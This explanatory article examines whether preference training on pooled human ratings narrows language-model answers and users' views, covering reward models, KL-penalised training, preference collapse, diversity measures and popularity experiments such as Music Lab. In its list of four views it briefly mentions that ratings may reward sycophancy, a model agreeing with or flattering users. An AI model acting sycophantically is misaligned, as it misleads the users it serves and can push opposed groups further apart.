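# Does training on pooled human ratings make language models and their users more alike?

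## How ratings train a model, and four things that could become more alike

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers collect judgments of which of two answers is better, pool them into a single score, and adjust the model until its answers score well. When people supply the judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising it. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT.

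Raters disagree about tone, length, politics and taste, but training combines their ratings into one score per answer. If the answers that please most raters earn the highest scores, a model may come to favour whatever is already popular. Because many people use the same few models, their writing and opinions might also become more alike. Researchers disagree about whether this happens and, where it does, whether the ratings cause it.

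### From base model to chat model

Every chat model begins as a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives both kinds of model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then continued with the kind of text found on web pages, mentioning the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

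The first step is supervised fine-tuning. The model still predicts text as before, but the text is now questions with good answers, written by people or other models. It learns to imitate those answers and is apt to pick up whatever they have in common, so this stage can narrow the range of what a model writes before anybody has rated anything.

Preference training comes next, and it works on whole answers. The model learns from comparisons, which push it towards one kind of answer and away from another but don't give it an answer to copy, as fine-tuning examples do. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe set the pattern. According to Lambert, it used about 10,000 example answers for fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts (what users type), and another 31,000 prompts for a last round of training.

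An experiment that compares a base model with a finished chat model measures the combined effect of all the training stages. Researchers can attribute a change to preference training only if they compare the model just before that stage with the model just after it. To attribute the change to human ratings, they also need to know that people made the judgments. In most of the popular public datasets for DPO-style training (a method explained below), other models made them.

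### From comparisons to a score

A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Different raters judge different pairs, and the developer combines all their choices into one dataset. The raters are not a representative sample of humanity, so the pool is skewed before any formula is applied to their choices. Casper and colleagues note that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, about half were between 25 and 34, and the company selected raters for agreement with its own researchers.

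The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that each answer to a prompt x has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Here exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training estimates the gap from the raters' choices, so if 73 of 100 raters chose A, the gap that fits best is one point.

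Developers can't collect ratings for every answer a model might give, so they train a reward model to score answers that no rater has seen. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers adjust it so that its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

The one-point gap does not show how much people disagree. The 73 choices might come from people who all lean mildly towards A and would each pick it about three times in four, or from 73 people who always want A and 27 who always want B. The gap is the same in both cases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats combining many annotators' comparisons into one scalar reward as an aggregation problem, whereas the usual formal account, as Casper and colleagues set it out, refers to a single human with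 a single set of wishes.

### Training the model to score well

The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this would go too far. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and a language model that chases its score hard enough ends up with answers that score well and that people dislike. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model it started as. The training objective is to choose the model π that maximises

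E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, y is an answer, E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the answers that π gives, and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. It is the average, over the answers π gives, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the answer to π_ref's, and it is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. The number β sets how heavily this difference counts against the score.

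Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and A scores one point higher. Giving A nine times in ten raises the average score by 0.4 and produces a divergence of 0.37. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.04, well below the gain. With β at 2, the penalty is 0.74, so the model does better keeping the even split than making this change. β therefore controls how far the pooled preference can change the mix of answers, including those that only a minority of raters wanted. The penalty protects only the variety the reference model has, which is little if fine-tuning has already removed most of it.

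Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model's.

### What could narrow

Complaints that AI makes everything the same conflate four different things, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

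The first thing that could become more alike is one model's answers to the same prompt. One way to test this is to ask a model for a short story sixteen times and count how many different stories it writes. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model concentrates on a few answers even though many would be acceptable. Almost all the direct evidence on preference training is about this kind of similarity.

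Answers can also become more alike across models, whether or not each model's own answers vary. If each of five models always recommends the same holiday town, but the town differs from model to model, no single model shows any variety, yet a person who asks all five still gets five suggestions. Conversely, each model can vary its answers while all of them draw on the same short list. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that models of different families and sizes largely agree on which points in a text matter, but their choices match human readers' only weakly. This finding concerns language models in general, not just those trained on ratings, and shared web data could produce it as easily as shared rating habits.

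Texts that people write with a model's help could also become more alike, although the writer can reject or rewrite the model's suggestions. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a model's ideas made individual stories better but more like one another.

Opinions are the furthest removed from training on ratings. Someone can use a model's phrasing in a cover letter without changing any of their beliefs. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that models make perspectives and reasoning more alike, as well as language, because they reproduce the statistical centre of their training text, which people then absorb and bring back into public discourse. The mechanism it proposes is next-token prediction, which would operate even if nobody had ever rated an answer.

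### Moving together and moving closer

With opinions there is a further trap. Suppose five people place themselves on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is full opposition to some policy and 10 is full support, and then all of them talk to the same model. Two things that might happen:

| | Views | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone rises by 0.5 | 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
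| Everyone moves halfway towards 5 | 3, 4, 4.5, 5, 6 | 4.5 | 1 |

The mean rises by half a point in both cases, but the five people disagree as much as before in the first case, while their spread halves in the second. A change in the mean is an opinion shift, and a fall in the spread is opinion convergence. Most experiments on persuasion are designed to detect shifts, and averages alone don't show whether opinions converged. Convergence can also occur without a shift, if everyone moves halfway towards 4.

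Convergence can also mean that the gap between opposed groups shrinks, but the members of each group can become more alike while that gap grows. Suppose one camp holds views of 2 and 4 on a numerical scale and the other holds views of 6 and 8. If the first camp settles on 2 and the second on 8, each camp becomes unanimous while the distance between their averages grows from 4 to 6. Whether people have become more alike depends on whether one looks at each camp separately or at both together.

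### How researchers measure variety

For opinions on a scale, the standard deviation will do. Texts are harder, and researchers mostly use three kinds of measure.

The most common measure uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which act as coordinates for a point in space, and texts with similar meanings land near each other. Researchers take every pair among, say, sixteen answers, measure the distance between the two points, and average the distances. The average is near 0 when the answers all mean much the same thing and near 1 when they have little in common.

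The Vendi score gives an effective number of distinct answers. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecologists, who count the effective number of species in a habitat. For n answers, one fills an n-by-n table with the similarity of each pair, divides it by n, and extracts its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which describe how much of the table each independent pattern in it accounts for. Then

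Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and n if they have nothing in common. If the answers fall into groups, identical within each group and completely different between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the answers. Sixteen answers score 2 if they split eight and eight, but only about 1.3 if they split fifteen and one, because the second group is so rare.

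Average distance can barely change when variety doubles, a weakness the Vendi score avoids. In a large sample divided evenly among unrelated kinds of answer, average distance is 0.90 with ten kinds and 0.95 with twenty. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied one property at a time (the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were) and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Average distance did fairly well on simulated data, but on sentences from Wikipedia its correlation with the correct ranking fell by about half, and the Vendi score did better on all three properties. Results also changed with the choice of embedding model. Answers may therefore have become less varied even if a study finds no change in average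 distance.

Effective numbers are easier to read, but they also depend on how they are measured. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of vibe coding (building software by describing it to an AI), reports a score of 12.0 for 73 websites, using a variant of the Vendi score that gives more weight to common types. Sorting the same sites into six types, and counting each site that didn't fit as its own type, gave 6.0 or 8.0 depending on the formula. Cropping the pages raised the Vendi score to as much as 16.3. Such numbers are useful for comparisons within one study but of very little use for comparisons across studies.

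The third kind of measure tracks variety in wording, for instance by counting how many different short runs of words a set of answers contains for its length. It is easy to compute, but it can rise even as the answers become more alike in content. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled sixteen answers per prompt from Olmo 3, an open model family, before and after its full course of training as a reasoning model. On story-writing prompts, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The wording had become more varied, but there were fewer distinct stories. Because the comparison spans every stage after the base model, it doesn't show which stage reduced the variety of stories.

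Some loss of variety is harmless, as when a model gives less varied answers because it has stopped making arithmetic mistakes. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone. On one set of programming tasks, less than a tenth of the fall in variety remained, but on a test of following instructions, 83% remained. They also point out that their measures can detect a narrower range of answers but can't identify which perspectives have disappeared. Knowing which ones have gone would be most useful on political or moral questions.

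### Four views

There are four main views of what the ratings do. The first is that pooling favours the majority by design, because a single score represents people who want different things and training pushes the model towards what most of them preferred. The second is that human ratings add little, and most of the narrowing comes from elsewhere in training, above all from the example answers that models imitate. The third is that ratings reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter whoever is asking, so people on opposite sides each hear their own opinion back and move further apart. The fourth is that if users' opinions converge, it is because people who held different beliefs get the same accurate information and some of them change their minds.

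## What experiments on popularity in music markets found, and when their findings apply to ratings

The worry that ratings favour whatever is already popular comes from research on hits. A few songs, books and films sell many times more than the average, yet the companies that sell them are bad at picking them in advance. For example, eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. These failures suggest that hits are not simply much better than everything else. One explanation for hits is cumulative advantage, in which early popularity brings more popularity, whatever the quality. A book that happens to find a few early buyers attracts more because people can see that others bought it.

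To find out how much luck affects popularity, researchers need to run the same market several times. Sales figures come from only one run, so they can't show how Harry Potter would have done with different first readers.

### Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran an experiment on a music website. Their 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, saw a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to any song. While it played, they rated it from one to five stars, and they could then download it for free.

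The site assigned a fifth of the visitors at random to an independent condition, where the menu showed only the names of bands and songs. It divided the rest evenly among eight "worlds", where the menu also showed how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and visitors couldn't see the counts in other worlds. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent condition as a measure of its quality, because it reflects how much this audience liked the song when nobody knew what anyone else had chosen.

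The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the unsorted run, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the sorted run, which had 7,192 people, those in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If mᵢ is song i's share of all downloads in a world and S is the number of songs, then

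G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S)

G is 0 if every song gets the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. If half the songs split the downloads equally and the other half got none, G would be 0.5.

The other measure is unpredictability, the average gap between a song's share in one world and its share in another. A song with 2%, 4% and 6% of the downloads in three worlds has gaps of 2, 2 and 4 points, so its unpredictability is about 2.7 points. The independent condition had only one world, so Salganik and colleagues split its visitors into two random halves a thousand times. The gaps between the halves show how much songs' shares vary through sampling alone.

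Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the figures for inequality and add a smaller third run, also sorted, with 2,930 older and more international participants:

| Run | Gini, independent | Gini, visible counts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Sorted | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Sorted, older participants | 0.27 | similar to the sorted run |

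Popularity was more unequal in every world with visible counts than in the independent condition, and more unequal in every world in the sorted run than in any in the unsorted run. Sorting increased inequality by changing what people listened to. In the unsorted run, visitors who saw the counts had about a 20% chance of playing the current number one and a 7% chance of playing a song of average popularity. In the sorted run, those chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

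Success was also less predictable when people could see the counts. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the sorted run than in the unsorted one, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. Predicting the shares in a sorted world from every song's share in the independent condition gave only 16% less error than guessing that all songs would do equally well.

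*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzed the data, separating the decision to try a song from the decision to download it. Other people's choices affected only whether participants tried a song, and after listening, participants went by their own taste. The run with older participants fits this account. They played about twice as many songs each, and success was more predictable than in the earlier sorted run. Salganik and Watts suspect that good songs were less likely to go unnoticed when people listened to more songs.

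### How long a false lead lasts

*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) tested whether false popularity can become real. Researchers inverted the true popularity ranking of a set of songs and let 12,207 people listen to and download them. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The market as a whole didn't settle into the false order, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered. Even so, the inversion made popularity match appeal less closely, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

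Even a single vote can have a lasting effect. For *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) spent five months studying 101,281 comments on a news site where readers vote comments up or down, and added one fake vote to each of a randomly chosen set. According to MIT News, the next reader was 32% more likely to upvote a comment with a planted upvote than an untouched one, and comments with a planted upvote ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes had no lasting effect, because readers voted those comments back up. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or the section called "fun". Some of the herding came from changed opinions and some from more people voting.

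*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) explains why some false leads last while others fade when people choose between two options, A and B, and see how many others chose each. Suppose B is more appealing, so that when the two are equally popular, a newcomer is more likely to pick B by a margin d. Let M be the jump in A's chance of being picked when A goes from just behind to just ahead. If M is larger than d, A can keep a majority indefinitely, even though people like it less.

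If d = 0.1 and M = 0.2, 45% of newcomers pick A at a tie, 35% when it is slightly behind, and 55% when it is slightly ahead. If luck puts A in front, most newcomers then choose it and the lead can hold. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that in this case A has at least a 13% chance of staying ahead for good. If d were 0.3, only 45% would pick A when it was slightly ahead, so a narrow lead would wear away.

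They checked the rule against three earlier experiments. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one trial for 28 of the 29 questions where M exceeded d, but for only 5 of the 26 where it didn't. One of those experiments gave the less appealing answer a fake head start of about 110 choices to 10 on seven questions, mostly matters of taste, and the more appealing answer recovered every time. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains that this can happen when many people follow the leading option but enough others choose what they think is best to narrow the gap, which gives the next people less reason to follow.

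### Opinions and estimates

People may care more about their politics than about songs, which are matters of taste. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested political opinions in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, which reports two experiments with 4,581 Democrats and Republicans. They chose statements on topics where few people had settled views, such as banning cryptocurrencies. In eight worlds, each statement's colour showed which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with it. In two control worlds, participants saw nothing about earlier answers.

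In the simpler of the two experiments, the parties' rates of agreement differed by about 10 percentage points on average in the control worlds. In the other worlds, they differed by 29 points among people who identified strongly with their party and 21 among the rest. Chance largely determined which party took which side. For 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more supportive in at least one world and Republicans were more supportive in at least one other. The later answers had a correlation of 0.67 with the alignment of the first ten people to answer, but only 0.18 with the results from the control worlds.

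When participants saw other people's choices, they moved towards their own party's side, which made each party more uniform and the population as a whole more divided. The experiment deliberately used unfamiliar issues, so its results don't show that opinions on abortion or taxes would flip as easily.

When questions have a correct answer, researchers can also test whether people who become more alike become more accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, and paid them for accuracy. The students worked in groups of twelve and estimated each quantity five times. Between attempts, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. When they could see other people's estimates,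 the spread of estimates fell sharply and the students grew more confident, but the group's collective estimate became hardly more accurate.

A simple identity shows how estimates can converge without the group learning anything:

(mean − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − mean)²

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the guesses, measured as their variance. Suppose the truth is 10 and three people guess 4, 8 and 12. Their mean is 8, so the group's squared error is 4. If everyone moves halfway towards the mean, the guesses become 6, 8 and 10. The average individual squared error falls from 14.7 to 6.7, but the spread falls by the same amount, so the group's squared error is still 4. An outsider looking at the guesses might even be worse off, because the truth was inside the original range of 4 to 12 and is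 now at the edge of a narrower one.

Researchers still disagree about how general this is. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that some earlier studies found that groups benefit from exchanging estimates, while others found bias and herding.

### Building on what was popular

People in these experiments chose among existing songs or answers, but language models write new text, so an experiment in which people both choose and create is a closer comparison. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,008 people to edit small black-and-white pictures on a 16-by-16 pixel grid. Each participant saw up to twelve recent pictures from a chain, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 pixels and added the new version to the chain. The researchers told them to make something that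 later participants would pick. In half of the 128 chains, each 60 rounds long, people could see how often others had picked each picture.

In the chains with visible counts, the pictures were more alike in their pixels, meaning and ancestry. Showing the counts also made success more unequal, raising the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69. Much of the 0.61 would arise even if people chose at random, because each chain had only about as many picks as pictures, which would leave many pictures unpicked.

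In the chains with counts, participants also altered fewer pixels, were more likely to extend an existing pattern, and were less likely to turn the picture into something new. A separate group of raters judged these chains' pictures from the first 48 rounds less creative and less aesthetically pleasing. There is weak evidence that this reversed in the last twelve rounds, perhaps because smaller changes do less harm to pictures that are already good.

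### What the effect needs, and what raters see

Cumulative advantage can occur only when people choose in sequence and later choosers are shown earlier choices, either as counts or through a display that puts popular items first. Even then, it may not occur. Planted upvotes made no lasting difference on some topics, and Gautheron and colleagues cite two studies that found no sign of popularity bias on Twitter.

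Developers collect ratings over days or months, but their order makes no difference if raters can't see earlier ones. A rater who compares two answers for a reward model usually works alone and sees no tally of other people's votes. The screen also doesn't put the more popular answer first. A single round of rating is therefore much more like Music Lab's independent condition than its eight worlds.

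In the terms Gelastopoulos and colleagues use, M is zero for a rater who doesn't know how others rated. If 55% of raters prefer B, the first ten might happen to favour A by seven to three, but the eleventh doesn't know that. As ratings accumulate, B's share approaches 55%, whereas in the music worlds an early lead that arose by chance could grow.

Another difference is that the counts in Music Lab worked by steering people towards certain songs, whereas raters are given both answers and are supposed to read both. So even if raters could see a tally, it might affect them less than it affects people choosing songs. This is uncertain, though, because planted upvotes changed some readers' opinions of a comment they had in front of them.

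Raters can still agree with one another without a feedback loop. For example, OpenAI selected raters who agreed with its own researchers, which would make ratings more uniform. Training can also amplify a preference the raters already had. If 55% of them prefer one kind of answer, the model can learn to give it almost every time. A model's habit of recommending famous songs isn't evidence of feedback in the ratings either, because web text already mentions famous songs more often.

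To distinguish amplification from cumulative advantage, researchers could collect ratings and train the model several times, each time with new raters from the same population. If training only amplifies what raters already prefer, roughly the same kinds of answers should win each time. If cumulative advantage is at work, the winners should vary more than sampling would explain, as the hit songs did from one music world to the next.

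### How the missing condition could return

Earlier ratings could influence raters who never see how others rated. Ratings shape the text that chat models produce, and raters read that text at work and elsewhere. Psychologists have documented that repeated exposure can make people like things more, so a style that won earlier ratings could gain an advantage in later ones. But it is conjecture that exposure to model text changes ratings enough to start a feedback loop. Music Lab can't be used to test this, because each person could take part only once and nobody had time to get used to a band.

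Successive rounds of training are another possible route. Developers often train a model on one batch of comparisons, then collect the next batch on answers from the improved model, as Meta did for Llama 2 with new ratings arriving weekly. This well-documented practice might make the winning style more common in the answers raters choose between. If a slight preference for bulleted lists in the first round leads the model to use them more, raters in the next round see more lists. Eventually both answers in most pairs might contain one, and a rater who dislikes lists could not vote against them in those pairs.

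Whether small early leads grow like this in practice is also conjecture, and mathematical models of repeated rounds can show only what follows from their assumptions. The picture experiment comes closest to testing this, but people in all its chains built on earlier winners, whether or not they saw counts. The experiment therefore measured what visible popularity adds to repeated selection, not the effect of repeated selection itself.

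Public rankings of models closely resemble the sorted list. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chat models, visitors see two answers and vote before they learn which models wrote them, but the site publishes the resulting ranking. Developers do tune models for this ranking. In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had optimised for conversation and that differed from the one it released. A high rank may then influence later votes, for instance because more people use the leading model and get used to its style, or because rival companies imitate it, but this is conjecture.

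If each company had its own feedback loop, with its own raters and early luck, its model might develop narrow habits, but those habits would differ between companies, as the charts did between the eight music worlds. If every company instead watched and copied from the same ranking, the same early luck would affect all their models and make them more alike.

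## The view that pooling ratings favours the majority by design

On this view, fitting one score to people who disagree, and then training a model against that score, can turn a modest majority into near-unanimous answers, even if every rater judges honestly and in private. This differs from how the music worlds produced hits, because in a single round of ratings, raters who work alone have no popularity chart to follow. Most of the argument is mathematical and applies equally when other models supply the judgments.

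### One score for people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model has no information about who gave which rating, so it scores answers higher when they leave out the grant. Suppose a paragraph about the grant leaves 80 of 100 students one point worse off, because they have to read something they don't need, and the other 20 students 20 points better off. The average student gains 3.2 points from the paragraph, but the answer without it wins 80% of comparisons.

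With more than two answers, the pooled score ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer when a randomly chosen rater compares them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers in the order of their Borda counts, provided there are enough comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any score.

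The proof, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* sets out in a few lines, starts from the fact that the best-fitting scores satisfy an equation for every answer y:

Borda(y) = average over other answers z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The left side is how often y wins, and the right side is how often the scores predict it will. If the prediction were too low, raising r(y) would improve the fit. Because the right side rises with r(y), answers that win more often get higher scores.

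The winner under this rule isn't always the majority's favourite. Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 55% of the time, so its Borda count is 55%. B beats A only 45% of the time but always beats C, so its count is 72.5%. B wins because nobody ranks it last, while 45 raters rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes this as favouring breadth of acceptability, and mentions the classic criticism that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

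The ranking also depends on which answers are in the pool. If C is a clumsier paraphrase of B, then B wins only because the model also produced C. Without C, A would win by 55 to 45. Language models produce many such paraphrases because their answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few meanings.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the scores. In the example, A then comes first because it wins both its comparisons, and the data no longer show that 45 raters ranked it last.

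Pooled scores still rank answers by average benefit if raters' departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because a few students care about the grant far more than the rest. The Borda count tends to give very strong likes and dislikes less weight than an average would. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't see this as purely a fault, since following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, which don't record how much anyone cares.

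One test of pooling used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters judged how helpful answers were and others judged how harmless they were. Reward models trained on these ratings then scored pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of the prompts, and the one trained only on the helpfulness ratings did so for 52%. The model trained on both sets did so for 25%, a compromise that matched neither group's judgments.

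The Borda result is only approximate for real reward models, which score all answers with the same parameters and so can't adjust each score separately. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that some simple reward models can rank one answer above another even when every rater preferred the second.

A model becomes less varied because of how training uses the pooled score, not because of the score itself. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, A's fitted score is log 4, or about 1.39 points, higher than B's, and a developer could in principle use that gap to make the model give A 80% of the time.

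### How training sharpens a majority

The training objective (the average score minus β times the divergence from the reference model) has a single best solution. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, derive it as follows. Dividing the objective by β doesn't change which model is best. Writing out the divergence then gives

E[r(x, y)/β + log π_ref(y|x) − log π(y|x)]

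where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. The first two terms add up to the logarithm of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Let Z be the sum of this product over all possible answers. Dividing by Z turns the products into probabilities:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

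When there are only two answers, A and B, Z cancels out of the ratio between them. The Bradley-Terry model makes exp(r(A) − r(B)) equal to p/(1 − p), where p is the share of raters who prefer A. Therefore

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state this as π(A) ∝ π_ref(A) · p^(1/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". The formula also holds for DPO, because DPO has the same objective.

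Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. Suppose raters split 80/20, or 4 to 1, and the reference model gives both answers equally often. With β at 0.1, the best model's odds are 4 to the 10th power, or 1,048,576 to 1, so it would give the minority's answer about once in a million attempts.

The next table shows how often the best model gives A, again with a reference model that gives both answers equally often.

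| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. At the usual values, even a 60/40 disagreement almost disappears from its answers.

The formula also works for several answers if p is the share of people who like an answer best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that favours none of the answers, the optimal model would recommend the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time. This version assumes that a single set of scores explains everybody's choices, which rules out compromise winners like B in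 the earlier example.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. They attribute much of this to the reference model. Even if the reward model matches the raters perfectly and β is 1, the trained model's odds of giving one answer over another are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's, so they match the raters' odds only if the reference model gave both answers equally often.

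Suppose the reference model gives A 90% of the time, but 60% of raters prefer B. With β at 1, the trained model still gives A about 86% of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives B about 86% of the time. Lowering β therefore moves the model from roughly its original behaviour to an exaggerated version of the majority's preference. Some value in between would produce the raters' 60/40 split on this prompt, but that value would differ between prompts.

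In experiments with two small open models, Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt. The reference model usually gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that answer length contributes to the reference model's lopsided probabilities. The probability of an exact wording shrinks with every added word, so a long answer is far less probable than a short one even if both make the same point. The gap may therefore not mean that the model had all but discarded one opinion before preference training began.

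It would be natural to blame collapse on poor training, which gets stuck on one good answer and misses the others. To test this explanation, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a perfectly trained model would look like. Taking logarithms of the ratio between two answers gives

log(π*(A) / π*(B)) = log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

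They describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, if the reference model gives two answers equally often, a score 0.1 higher makes one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. The objective therefore has a concentrated solution, and better optimization would bring a model closer to collapse. Their analysis covers any kind of score, including automatic marks for correct answers in mathematics, so it isn't specific to human ratings.

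Answers with equal scores are an exception, because they keep the ratio they had in the reference model whatever the value of β. If raters like two answers equally, training doesn't narrow the choice between them, but it also doesn't make the rarer answer more common relative to the other.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that a fully trained model would pick one of two synonyms nearly every time, even if people have no strong preference between them. This happens only if raters prefer one word at least slightly. If they split exactly 50/50, the trained model keeps the reference model's ratio. If they split 51/49 and the reference model uses both words equally, the trained model picks the preferred word 60% of the time with β at 0.1 and 98% of the time with β at 0.01.

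### When raters prefer familiar text

On many prompts, such as requests for a joke about coffee, raters have little reason to prefer one acceptable answer to another. *Verbalized Sampling* (2026) argues that raters break such ties in favour of whatever sounds familiar, a tendency it calls typicality bias. It cites research showing that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Unlike the formulas above, this argument depends on the psychology of human raters.

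The paper models the raters' score as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real merit and ε(x) is noise. The reference model is a base model, and the logarithm of the probability it gives an answer stands in for how typical the text is. The number α measures how much raters favour typical text beyond its merit. A base model gives higher probabilities to the kinds of text common in its training data, so a positive α would mean that raters favour text that is already common.

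To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using the base version of GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

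Putting this score into the formula for the best model gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all answers of equal merit, so among them training raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to add up to 1. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Two equally good jokes that the base model tells 60% and 40% of the time then get weights of 0.36 and 0.16, so the trained model tells them about 69% and 31% of the time. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7 and the split about 94% to 6%.

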